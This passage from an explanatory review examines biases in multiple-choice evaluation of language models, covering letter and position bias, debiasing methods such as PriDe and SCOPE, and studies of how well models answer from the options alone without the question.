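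Both tests also change more than intended. A list lettered B, D, A, C is unusual, and the format may have created some bias of its own. With lists like this, gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on MMLU fell by more than three points. Removing the letters also changes the scoring method, because the model can no longer answer with a letter. Zheng and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo write out its chosen option, and for the open models they compared the likelihoods of the option texts, corrected for length. The drop in RStd could come from removing the letters or from the new scoring method.

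### Rare symbols

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test on eleven open models with about 3 to 70 billion parameters. They moved each option together with its letter, which again left the letters out of order. RStd on MMLU barely changed for four models, rose by 2.7 to 15.2 points for another four, and fell by 3.8 to 9.0 points for the remaining three. Accuracy fell for all eleven. Because the changes in RStd vary so much, Alzahrani and colleagues call the test inconclusive as evidence against position bias.

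That may be too pessimistic, since the models could differ. Llama-2-70b-chat's RStd dropped from 11.0 to 1.9, while that of Llama-2-70b, the same model before chat training, stayed at about 3.3. If RStd compares letters here, as it does in the original experiment, most of the chat model's bias was about place. Such differences between models would weaken the claim that letters are the main cause in general, but the test could still be useful for a single model.

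Alzahrani and colleagues then replaced A, B, C and D with œ, §, the Cyrillic letter Ze and ü. These symbols are rare in text and have no order that a model could have learned from exam papers. If selection bias came only from familiarity with A, B, C and D, the new symbols should have reduced it. On the full MMLU, they increased RStd for ten of the eleven models and left it unchanged for Llama-2-70b. Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 25 points. The smallest, phi-2, dropped from 54% to 30%, and its RStd rose from 4 to 39. A more common set of symbols ($, &, # and @) raised RStd for nine of the eleven models.

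In that test the symbols always appeared in the same order, so symbol and place still went together. To separate them, Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled either the texts or the symbols. They used three MMLU subjects (college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts) whose questions they had checked and edited by hand, so that no option referred to its position or to another option. Averaged over the eleven models, the results were:

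| Labels and order | Accuracy | RStd |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| Rare symbols in a fixed order | 34.1% | 25.3 |
| Rare symbols, texts shuffled | 30.7% | 24.4 |
| Rare symbols, symbols shuffled | 32.8% | 18.2 |

Shuffling the texts made little difference on average, as expected, because each symbol kept its place. Shuffling the symbols lowered RStd by about seven points, and phi-2 accounted for more than a third of that drop. Part of the bias therefore seems to depend on symbols being in their usual places, but much of it remains when they are moved.

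It is harder to tell how much of the effect is due to the symbols, because Alzahrani and colleagues describe RStd both as a measure of preference for an answer choice and as a measure of preference for a position. These are different quantities once the symbols move around. The remaining 18 points are mostly label bias if RStd compares symbols, but mostly position bias if it compares positions.

The sample is also small. Each subject has about 100 questions, or roughly 25 for each symbol, so chance alone can produce an RStd of several points. With ordinary letters, Llama-2-70b had an RStd of 14.6 on these subjects but only 3.2 on the whole benchmark. Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that both kinds of bias are present and hard to reduce, but acknowledge that they could not measure how much each contributes.

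### Reading a letter and writing one

Option letters appear both in the prompt and in the model's answer. Another experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues separates these two uses. They kept the prompt the same, with A to D in front of the options, but compared the likelihoods of the option texts instead of the letters. RStd on MMLU fell for nine of the eleven models, and for Llama-2-7b-chat it went from 16.1 to 3.5. Since the letters were still in the prompt, much of the bias must have come from having to answer with one. However, accuracy also fell by 4 to 17 points.

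The result partly supports Zheng and colleagues' explanation, which concerns the probability a model gives to a letter when it answers. It also shows that their no-letter test would probably have reduced RStd even if they had left the letters in the prompt.

*ABCD: All Biases Come Disguised* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) reports a similar result with questions that have no right answer. Its NonsenseQA dataset consists of 1,000 strings of random words, each with four random options, one of them arbitrarily marked as correct. A model should get 25% by chance. Each prompt also had five solved examples, and the researchers put the correct option in the same position in the examples and the question. With ordinary letters, the thirteen models' average accuracies ranged from 40% (Ministral-3-8B) to 95% (GPT-OSS-20B). GPT-OSS explicitly referred to the examples' answers when reasoning about the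 new question.

Nowak and colleagues then varied the labels and the form of the answer separately. When dashes replaced the letters in the list but models still answered by letter, some models, including Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, kept very high scores. When the list kept its letters but models wrote their answers out in full, the researchers counted six models close to chance, and eight when they made both changes. The form of the answer mattered more than the labels in the list. However, this experiment mainly measures how easily a model copies a pattern from the examples, which is different from a standing preference for a letter.

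Sometimes the error is visible in the model's own text. Nowak and colleagues give an example from ARC in which Gemma-3-12B reasons to the right content but gives the wrong letter. When it has to write out the option instead, its answer matches its reasoning.

None of these experiments shows how a model gets from an option's content to its letter. Alzahrani and colleagues expect the explanation to come from interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a network. *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) mentions two such attempts. Li and Gao analysed and reduced a position preference inside the GPT-2 models, and Choi and colleagues removed internal nodes that they held responsible for selection bias. GPT-2 is much smaller than newer models, which may use a different mechanism.

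### Answering without letters

Nowak and colleagues turned their findings into a procedure for ordinary benchmarks. Every option gets the same label, a dash, and the prompt asks the model to reason and then repeat its chosen option word for word. A small second model converts this answer and each option into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and a program selects the option whose vector is closest to the answer's. This matching lets the model paraphrase a little. In a timing test with Gemma-3-12B, the procedure took about 3% longer than the usual one.

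They compared it with ordinary letter answers on thirteen open models of up to about 30 billion parameters. Each model took each benchmark in its original order, then once for each answer position, with every right answer moved to that position. The variance of accuracy over these runs fell on average to 0.33 of its former value, the threefold reduction the paper reports. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the spread of scores in percentage points fell by a factor of about 1.7.

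Accuracy changes differ widely between benchmarks, which the average does not show. The changes below are in points, averaged over the thirteen models. CommonsenseQA is a five-option test of everyday knowledge.

| Benchmark | Variance with dashes, relative to letters | Change in accuracy, all runs | Change in accuracy, original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.11 | −4.6 | +0.5 |
| ARC | 0.33 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
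| GPQA | 0.49 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.99 | −3.6 | −2.5 |

On INCLUDE, a set of examination questions in several languages, the ratio was 0.23.

Much of the improvement on CommonsenseQA comes from how the researchers set up the examples. As on NonsenseQA, they moved the right answer in the five examples along with the one in the question, so a model answering by letter could copy the pattern. Nemotron-3-Nano scored 64% with letters in the original order and up to 94% in the other runs. With dashes, its scores stayed between 73% and 75%. A large part of the apparent drop in accuracy with dashes is therefore the loss of this shortcut, which is why the change is slightly positive in the original order.

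GPQA gives a fairer estimate because the researchers did not change its examples. Variance roughly halved, and it fell for nine of the thirteen models. On MMLU-Pro, variance hardly changed on average.

The drop in accuracy also depends on the model. On MMLU-Pro in the original order, Gemma-3-27B lost 0.3 points, Phi-4 lost 5.7 and Nemotron-3-Nano lost 8.3. Some of this loss might come from the matching step. Nowak and colleagues found that the choice of matching model made little difference, but they tested this on CommonsenseQA, where the options are short everyday phrases. Numbers or formulas that differ by one character could be harder to tell apart.

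More even accuracy did not always mean more consistent answers. The researchers also measured how similar a model's answers to the same question were across runs, which resembles the flip rate. With dashes, ten of the thirteen models became more consistent on GPQA, but eleven became less consistent on MMLU-Pro.

The procedure is not designed to remove position bias, since the options still appear in a list. Nowak and colleagues think this bias explains why many models did best on MMLU-Pro with the options in their original order. Phi-4 scored 58% in that order but averaged 43% over all runs with letters, and the gap was almost as large with dashes. A preference for certain positions can't explain the gap by itself, because if the right answers were spread evenly across positions, the average would be close to the original score. Either the right answers in MMLU-Pro are concentrated in the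 positions models prefer, or something else made the original order easier. Models that had seen the questions in that order during training would show the same pattern.

### PriDe: estimating the preference and dividing it out

Zheng and colleagues also propose a way to correct the model's probabilities afterwards, without changing the test as relabelling does. Their method, PriDe (short for debiasing with prior estimation), treats the probability of a letter as the product of the model's prior probability for that letter, whatever text is next to it, and its probability for the text itself.

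For a question with n options, let Oᵣ(i) be the probability the model gives to letter i when the options are in order r. PriDe assumes that

Oᵣ(i) = L(i) × C(text at i in order r) / Zᵣ

where L(i) is the letter prior, C is the content term, and Zᵣ is a number that makes the probabilities for that order add up to 1. The researchers observe only the left-hand side and want to find C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

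log Oᵣ(i) = log L(i) + log C(text at i in order r) − log Zᵣ

Now they ask the question in all n rotations and average this equation over them. The first term stays log L(i), because the prior doesn't change with the order. In the second term, each text stands next to each letter exactly once, so its average is the same for every letter. The average of log Zᵣ is also the same for every letter. This leaves

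average of log Oᵣ(i) = log L(i) + a constant

Undoing the logarithm and rescaling so that the letters' values add up to 1 gives the prior L(i), which is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities that letter i received. Dividing an observed probability by the prior and rescaling again gives the corrected probability for the text. The calculation does not use the answer key.

Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives A a probability of 0.8 when the right answer is at A and 0.6 when it is at B. It picks A both times, so it is wrong the second time. The calculation goes as follows:

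| | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer at A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right answer at B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Geometric mean | √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.693 | √(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.283 |
| Prior, rescaled | 0.71 | 0.29 |

In the first order, dividing by the prior gives 0.8/0.71 = 1.13 for A and 0.2/0.29 = 0.69 for B. After rescaling, the right answer's probability is 1.13/(1.13 + 0.69) = 0.62. In the second order, the same division gives 0.6/0.71 = 0.85 for A and 0.4/0.29 = 1.38 for B, and the right answer's probability is again 0.62. The correction keeps the first answer and changes the second from wrong to right.

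A simple average would also have worked here, since the right answer received 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.6 on average. But PriDe needs fewer requests because it doesn't rotate every question. Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior on a small sample, such as 5% of the test, average the results, and apply that one prior to the other questions in their original order. With four options, this takes 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 requests per question instead of four.

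Using one prior for all questions can also cause errors. Suppose the model gives A 0.65 on a new two-option question. Dividing each option's probability by its prior, which is 0.71 for A, and rescaling brings A down to about 0.43, so the corrected answer is B. If A was right, the correction has made a correct answer wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that changes from wrong to right always outnumbered changes from right to wrong. The model had little confidence in most of the answers that changed, and the new answer was usually its previous second choice.

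PriDe assumes that a model's preference for each option's text doesn't depend on the order of the options. "All of the above" violates this assumption, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's finding that the distance between a model's top two options in the list matters also contradicts it. The method also assumes that the letter prior is the same in every order and roughly the same from one question to the next. Estimates of the prior were stable for samples of 2% to 20% of a test, and they carried over reasonably well between subjects. When the subjects were very different, as when a prior estimated on MMLU's humanities questions was used on ARC, accuracy sometimes fell slightly.

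The two-option example cannot test these assumptions, because some combination of a prior and a content term will always fit two probabilities exactly. Four options in four rotations give twelve independent probabilities but only six unknowns, so a poor fit would be visible.

The "letter prior" also includes any preference for places. Each letter keeps the same place in every rotation, so the calculation removes both preferences without separating them. This is convenient for correcting scores, but it means PriDe's success is not evidence that the letters cause the bias.

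Finally, PriDe needs the model's probabilities for the answer letters. gpt-3.5-turbo did not provide them, so Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers to estimate each set, which takes away most of the computation PriDe saves. A letter that never comes up in 100 draws also gets an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes its letter, so the letter's probability probably reflects little of the model's earlier uncertainty.

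### SCOPE: putting the answer where the model rarely looks

Jeong and colleagues choose where to put the right answer based on each model's position bias. To measure that bias, they send the model about a thousand null prompts, which tell it to choose between meaningless strings of letters, and record how often it picks each position. They then give every option the same label, so that the model can favour a position but not a letter, and put the right answer most often in the positions the model picks least.

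If pᵢ is the share of null prompts on which the model chose place i, the right answer goes to place i with probability

qᵢ = (1/pᵢ) / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ)

A model that guesses by place alone is then right with probability p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ = n / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ), which is never more than 1/n. For example, if the model's preferences for four places are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the right answer goes to those places with probabilities of 12%, 16%, 24% and 48%, and the model is right 19.2% of the time.

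Jeong and colleagues present this limit as a guarantee of fairness, but random placement already holds blind guesses to exactly 1/n. SCOPE pushes biased models' guesses below chance. If two models can each answer 60% of a test and guess on the rest, one without bias and one with the preferences above, both would score 70% with random placement, but the biased one would score 67.7% under SCOPE.

The penalty can be much larger. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MMLU, the paper reports a 0.4% success rate for blind guesses. By the formula, any place the model chose on at least 5% of null prompts holds the right answer on at most 2% of questions. This is close to a test in which the right answer is always in the place the model is least likely to guess.

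The method depends on a model favouring the same places when it guesses on a real question as when it chooses between meaningless strings. Otherwise, the right answer may end up in a place the model favours on real questions. Jeong and colleagues also claim that any accuracy above 1/n must come from understanding the content, but a model that picks the longest option can beat 1/n wherever the right answer stands. They acknowledge elsewhere that biases related to length and word frequency may remain.

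SCOPE also moves the distractor most similar to the right answer farther from it. When Jeong and colleagues separated the two in a trial with Claude 3 Haiku, the rate at which the model chose that distractor fell from 42% to 33%. Accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point, so the model mostly chose other wrong answers instead.

In a different trial with the same model, removing the labels from MMLU questions left accuracy almost unchanged at 67.1%, and shuffling the options lowered it to 64.6%. Doing both lowered it to 23.8%. Jeong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model could no longer use shortcuts. But 23.8% is about what random guessing would give, and the models Nowak and colleagues tested lost only a few points when they answered without letters and with the right answer moved. A fault in matching the answers to the shuffled options seems a more likely explanation.

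In the main results, on 500 CommonsenseQA questions, the correction did not improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy. The model was right in at least three of five attempts on 419 questions before the correction and on 417 after it. Its answers did become more consistent, with the number of questions it got right all five times rising from 337 to 398 and the number it got wrong all five times rising from 34 to 59. (The paper's running text instead gives 96 and 104 for the consistently right answers.) All five attempts used the same prompt, so these figures measure how much the model's answers vary between runs, not whether they depend on the order of the options.

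## Prompting models with the options but not the question

To test whether a model can find the correct answer from the wording of the options, researchers show it the options without the question, ask it to pick the right one, and report its choices-only accuracy. Reordering or relabelling the options cannot detect this shortcut.

The glucose item from MMLU shows why the result is hard to interpret. Without the question, a reader sees only the options GLUT4 transporters, insulin, hexokinase and monocarboxylic acid transporters. Someone who knows biochemistry will notice that the first three all relate to glucose, suspect a question about how cells absorb it, and choose GLUT4. Someone who doesn't can only guess, so beating chance on this item without the question still depends on knowing biochemistry.

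### What accuracy above chance can mean

If one letter is correct more often than the others, a model can beat chance just by favouring it. Researchers therefore often compare models with the majority baseline, which is the score from always picking the most common letter in the answer key. A fixed preference for certain letters or positions can't beat this baseline, except by luck.

If a model sees only the options and clearly scores higher than it would by always choosing the most common answer position, it has either seen the items before or used the content of the options. Its accuracy alone doesn't show which, or how it used the options. It may have relied on a cue such as length, avoided options it knew were false and so unlikely to be right, picked the odd one out, or worked out the missing question and answered it.

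Accuracy without the question doesn't measure how much of a model's ordinary score comes from shortcuts. A model that scores 95% with the questions and 55% without them may still have used every question when it was given them. Experiments that keep the question and alter the options test this more directly.

### The first study of prompted models

Researchers had already trained classifiers on the options alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) say their study, *Artifacts or Abduction*, is the first to show that language models can also do well without the question when given only a prompt with a few solved examples. They tested LLaMA-2 (70 billion parameters), Falcon (40 billion), Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. Each prompt started with 5 to 25 solved examples, depending on the benchmark, which also left out the questions. It then listed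 the four options for the test item and ended with "Answer:".

Given only the options, the models significantly beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. LLaMA-2 did best on HellaSwag, with 58.5% accuracy, or 0.45 after normalisation for chance. Larger models tended to score higher, and within the LLaMA-2 family, choices-only accuracy rose from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters.

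The high score on HellaSwag is probably because people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the distractors, so the two may differ in style. The researchers trained T5, an older and smaller model, on the options alone. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed close to the majority baseline on ARC. The large models' success on ARC therefore seems to depend on knowledge from their general training, not just on word patterns in the benchmark.

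### Did the models remember the answers?

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations, beginning with memorisation. A model that had seen the benchmark in training might remember the correct letters. To test this, the researchers restored the question and removed everything that distinguished the options. One prompt repeated the right answer four times, another left all four options blank, and a third had no list of options. Only a model that remembered the letter for that question could do well.

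The models beat the majority baseline on these prompts only once, and barely. This is good evidence that they hadn't memorised the answer letters, but the test could miss other kinds of memorisation. As the researchers point out, a model might have trained on the same items with the options in a different order. A model might also have memorised the text of the right answer but not its letter. It would then recognise the answer in a choices-only prompt, but not in a prompt with four identical options.

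### Judging each option alone

The next experiment tested whether models evaluate options one by one or compare them. A model might rate the plausibility of each option separately and choose the highest. It might also use a pattern across the options, such as three odd numbers and one even number, which requires seeing the whole list.

To separate these, Balepur and colleagues showed each option by itself and asked whether it was true or false. They then converted the four verdicts into a score for the item:

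- 0.25 if the model called every option false, since it would then have to guess
- 0 if it called at least one option true but not the key
- 1/m if it called m options true, including the key

For example, a model that accepts the key and one distractor scores 0.5, the chance of picking the key at random from those two.

On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together. LLaMA-2 showed the same pattern on HellaSwag, but Mixtral and Phi-2 did better there with separate judgments. The researchers left out Falcon because it could barely do the true-or-false task. They conclude that judgments of individual options don't fully explain choices-only accuracy, and that models probably also use relations between the options.

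The scoring rule weakens this conclusion because it ignores the probability a model assigns to each option. Suppose a model, judging each option alone, gives the correct option a 90% chance of being true and the three distractors 80%, 70% and 60%. It labels all four true and scores 0.25. But picking the option with the highest probability would give the right answer without using relations between the options. Part of the gap between the two formats may therefore come from forcing the model to answer true or false.

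### Guessing the missing question

In the last experiment, the model first wrote a question to fit the options and then, in a separate prompt, answered its own question. For comparison, it also received the options with an unrelated question from the same benchmark.

The models did better with the questions they guessed than with random ones in 11 of 12 cases, so the guesses contained some useful information. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was close to that with the choices-only prompt, and on HellaSwag three of the four models did better. The two methods also tended to succeed on the same items. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.32, well below what one would expect if models always answered the choices-only prompt by guessing the question.

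Some examples from ARC, shortened here, show how the guesses could succeed or fail:

| Options | Original question | Model's guess | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass bottle, metal can, plastic bottle, apple core | Which will decay fastest? | Which is most likely to be biodegradable? | Apple core (right) |
| Rocks, water, frogs, soil | Which part of a pond shelters small fish? | Which is a nonliving part of an ecosystem? | Rocks (right) |
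| Aluminium, copper, plastic, water | Which is least likely to let electricity flow? | Which is the best conductor? | Copper (wrong) |

In the first example, Mixtral inferred the main point of the question. Falcon guessed the wrong question about the pond, and water would have answered that question as well as rocks, so Falcon's correct choice was partly luck. LLaMA-2 identified the topic of the last question but reversed its meaning. A list of materials doesn't show whether the question is about the best conductor or the worst.

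The researchers then checked 50 ARC items that LLaMA-2 got right by this method and 50 that it got wrong. Among the 50 successes, 43 of the guessed questions had an answer among the options. Of those 43, 42% matched the original question and the rest were about something else. None of the guesses for the 50 failures matched, which is unsurprising because a model that recovers the original question will usually answer it correctly.

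Two questions are "matched" if they test the same knowledge. The researchers applied this fairly loosely, counting a short question about high demand for lumber and a low supply of trees as equivalent to a long one about logging companies that don't replant.

In a separate sample of 100 guessed questions, 28 matched the original question, 57 were different but answerable, and 15 had no answer among the options. One of the researchers answered all of them with the help of Google. The answer was the original question's correct option for every matching question and for 29.3% of the different ones. Balepur and colleagues see this as a sign that even a wrong guess tends to point towards the correct option, but with only 57 questions, 29.3% is too close to the 25% expected by chance to support that conclusion.

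### Does reasoning help without the question?

The models in the 2024 study answered without reasoning first. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without the question, both directly and after reasoning. The researchers used the model's own reasoning mode where they could turn it on and off, and otherwise asked for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt. They gave no solved examples, so a model couldn't learn what correct options tend to look like from the prompt.

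All twelve models scored well above random guessing when they saw only the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, or 0.41 on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. Reasoning significantly improved options-only accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, fewer than the 25 in which it helped when the models also saw the question (the paper's introduction gives 27 instead of 25).

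Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made its reasoning much longer but its choices-only accuracy only slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same trend. Extra effort also didn't significantly improve these models' accuracy when they were given the question, so the small effect isn't specific to guessing from the options.

The most worrying result was on SuperGPQA, the hardest of the three benchmarks, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R did almost as well without the question as with it when answering directly. Their scores on the full questions could therefore have come largely from the options. The gap between the two conditions was noticeably wider when the models used reasoning.

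### Strategies in the reasoning

Reasoning models also write traces that supposedly show how they reached their answers. One of the researchers read 180 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B, covering both right and wrong choices-only answers on ARC. The researcher grouped the methods into five strategies, and a colleague who independently labelled 20 traces agreed 93% of the time.

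| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact about an option | That living things need energy is a universal truth |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Naming patterns among the options | Three of these are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | The question must be about getting reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

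Balepur and colleagues regard only the use of shallow cues as a clear way around the test, since the other four strategies use skills that a multiple-choice question normally tests, or go beyond them. A regression on the ARC traces partly supports this distinction. Traces with a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in the right answer, while none of the other strategies made a significant difference. On MMLU, no strategy predicted whether the model answered correctly.

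Inferring a question therefore didn't in itself make a right answer more likely, and how closely the inferred question matched the original mattered much more. On ARC, the inferred question matched the original in 83% of the cases where the model answered correctly, compared with 9% where it answered wrongly. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

In one trace, for example, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. The model identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal, so either could be the odd one out. It chose trees because questions about renewable resources seemed more common in schools. This guess requires some knowledge of science, but also of what examiners tend to ask.

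The high match rate doesn't prove that models infer the question before choosing an answer. A model could pick an option because of a cue and then write a question to suit it. If that option is the correct answer, the question will often resemble the original. For example, a model could choose the apple core because it is the only food on the list, then write a question about decay. Either order would produce a much higher match rate for right answers than for wrong ones.

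### The odd one out

It is also hard to distinguish a pattern from a shallow cue. In the researchers' main example, an ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The answer was right, but the reason has nothing to do with chemistry. The used soda can among the recycling options has the same weakness.

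Balepur and colleagues replaced the correct option, a car engine, with a gas stove, so that it was a kitchen object like the other options. Gemini then wrongly chose the glass bottle. They present this as a way to repair flawed test items, by reading the model's trace to find the shallow cue and then applying the item-writing rule that the cue breaks. In this case, the rule is that options should be similar in content.

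After the repair, Gemini still looked for the odd one out, but this time that strategy led it to a distractor. In the new trace, it singled out the glass bottle because the other three options heat or preserve things. The repair therefore worked without making the options equally similar. The example covers one item and one model, so it doesn't show how often such a repair would succeed.

The researchers count Gemini's reasoning here as shallow. But their example of a pattern, noticing that three of four resources are non-renewable, is also a way of finding the odd one out. The difference is that renewability, unlike belonging in a kitchen, is part of school science. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the subject of the test, and another reader might sort some traces differently.

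### Can the traces be trusted?

A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Faithfulness is hard to prove, and the researchers call the traces soft evidence. They ran three checks:

- **Stable answers.** Models kept the same answer after reasoning much more often than chance would predict. This suggests that reasoning doesn't completely change how they choose, but a model could keep its answer and invent a reason for it.
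- **Support for the answer.** GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked more than 90% of the time. An invented justification would usually pass this check too.
- **Planted changes.** The researchers altered the options of 42 ARC items, for example by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana". The models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer.

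The last check is the strongest, but a banana is easy to notice among scientific purposes. The check therefore gives little assurance that a model would, or even could, mention a slight preference for longer options.

The prompt creates a different problem. It told models to use "any strategy necessary" to find the answer, so the traces show what models can do when someone asks them to guess. To see how much the wording mattered, the researchers repeated the test on six models with a more standard prompt from Inspect, an evaluation library from the UK AI Security Institute. They also tried adding "I don't know" as a fifth option. The choices-only results on ARC were:

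| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Reasoning, "I don't know" added | Reasoning, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 50.8% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 48.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 45.3% | 42.0% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 45.0% | 45.9% |

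The standard prompt lowered accuracy by about seven points for Flash-Lite and by less for most of the others, mainly because models declined to answer more often. But every score stayed far above 25%. The prompt's wording affects how willing models are to guess, but it can't explain most of their success.

### Guessing or remembering

Models may also recover missing questions because they saw the benchmark in training, a problem known as contamination. Neither study found a guess that matched an original question word for word, but a model can remember the gist of a question without its exact wording. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

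In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) treat the ability to reconstruct a question from its options as a sign of memorisation. They gave fourteen models the options from 2,576 medical examination questions and asked them to write the missing question. Another model judged whether each result matched the original. The strongest models recovered about one question in four. Many of the originals describe a specific patient, so Nananukul and Kejriwal think a model that recovers such a case from four options has probably seen it before.

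A model could also infer a question from distinctive options without having memorized it. For example, four treatments for the same disease narrow down the question a great deal. The prompt also asked only for a question that tests the same knowledge, which is easier to produce than the patient's details. One study can therefore interpret a result as memory while another interprets the same result as reasoning.

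When given both the question and the options, the models' accuracy wasn't much lower on questions they couldn't reconstruct from the options alone. If models reconstruct questions from memory, then their scores didn't depend much on remembered questions. But they may instead infer the questions from the options, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about contamination.

### Newer models on a judges' examination

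*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports choices-only tests on 11,990 four-option questions from a Ukrainian examination for appeal court judges. Given each question's options in eight random orders, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right answer 38.3% of the time. It got 1,419 questions right in all eight orders, whereas fewer than one would be expected from blind guessing. Its correct answers were therefore concentrated in a minority of the questions.

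Simple cues explain little of this. Picking the longest option would score 27.8%, and picking the one with the most words would score 30.1%. Correct options also weren't just quotations from the law. A program that searched Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option usually found no match or several, so it would score 12.8%.

Ovcharov concludes that the right options sound more like real law. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is to carry out minor everyday transactions, and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't the legal term. Someone who knows the civil code could spot the wrong term without seeing the question, though Ovcharov didn't test whether people do.

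The study also uses the fixed-key method to remove position bias from choices-only scores. A model that ignores the content averages 25% over the four positions of the key, whichever positions it prefers, so anything above that comes from the content of the options. Without this method, a preference for one position can raise a model's score. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 29.2%, but it answered A on 92% of the items and A was the most common key.

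Ovcharov then tried to clean up the exam by removing every item that Haiku had answered correctly in at least five of the eight orders. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items. This below-chance score was expected, because the filter kept the items on which Haiku did badly. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same items without seeing the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 24.0 points above chance after the correction for position, GPT-5.4 was 10.5 points above and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 8.1. The other fourteen models not used in the filtering scored within 3.1 points of chance.

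The ability to find the key without the question thus varies widely between models, and a test that one model can't answer from the options alone can still be answerable by a stronger one. Differences in prompt wording, option labels and amount of reasoning didn't explain the high scores, and Ovcharov found no sign that the models remembered the items. Rewriting the distractors didn't solve the problem either. Choices-only accuracy fell to 16.8%, so the distractors had become more attractive than the key, and a test-taker who knew this could avoid the most attractive option.

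On LEXam, a benchmark of law examinations, models given only the options scored no better than chance. The options take the form "i and iii" and refer to statements in the question, so they mean nothing without it. The earlier result was also on law questions, so the difference in accuracy comes from the format.

### A flaw in the test, or partial knowledge?

Researchers disagree about what choices-only success means for a benchmark. Ovcharov counts a score as evidence of competence only to the extent that a model couldn't have found the correct answer without the question. Balepur and colleagues attribute to Chandak and colleagues, among others, the similar view that models succeed through shallow cues and may also use them when given the question.

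They disagree, arguing that a model can find the correct answer by recalling facts, rejecting false statements or working out what the question must be. Students who only partly know a subject do the same in exams. On their view, choices-only accuracy alone can't show that a benchmark is flawed. But they don't defend every such success, and they want benchmark builders to fix items like the one about the car engine.

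Much of the disagreement is about what a test is supposed to measure. ARC tests school science, and a model that answers by knowing that an apple core will rot and glass won't has used school science. HellaSwag tests whether a model can judge how a text is likely to continue, which it can't do without seeing the text. The judges' examination is somewhere in between, because recognising the correct legal phrase requires knowledge of the law, but a judge also has to know which rule applies to the case.

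The partial-knowledge argument is strongest for a model that infers the question and then answers it, because the model still needs the knowledge that the item was written to test. But the options can make an item easier than it looks. If three of the four statements are false, a test-taker only has to recognise the true one, yet earns the same mark as on an item where all four are true and choosing between them requires understanding the question. And if a benchmark is meant to predict how well a model answers questions from users, who don't supply options, then skill at reading the options inflates the score even when it draws on real knowledge.

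It is still unclear how much of the success comes from legitimate knowledge. The traces suggest that shallow cues are a minority strategy on ARC, but the traces may not be faithful, and the line between patterns and cues is debatable. BenchMarker, the audit toolkit by Balepur and colleagues, gives a model only the choices and asks for an answer and a guess at the missing question. A second model then compares the guess with the original. This shows which questions a model can recover, but not whether it inferred or remembered them.

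*Artifacts or Abduction* recommends that researchers report choices-only accuracy alongside ordinary accuracy. It also suggests writing questions in pairs, like the Winograd schemas, an older test in which a small change to a sentence reverses the right answer. If two questions share options but have different correct answers, a model given only the options can't average more than 50% on the pair. If four questions share four options and each option is correct exactly once, the model's average falls to 25%. These limits apply to any strategy based only on the options, so researchers don't have to decide which strategies are legitimate.

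## Training classifiers on the options, and auditing the questions

When researchers prompt a model with the options alone, the result depends on the model they choose. To learn about the test itself, they can train a classifier on just the options from many items, with the correct ones labelled, and then test it on items it has not seen. If it beats chance, the right and wrong options in that benchmark differ in some regular way. Separability, the extent of that difference, is a property of the test, and a model that sees the question may or may not use the difference.

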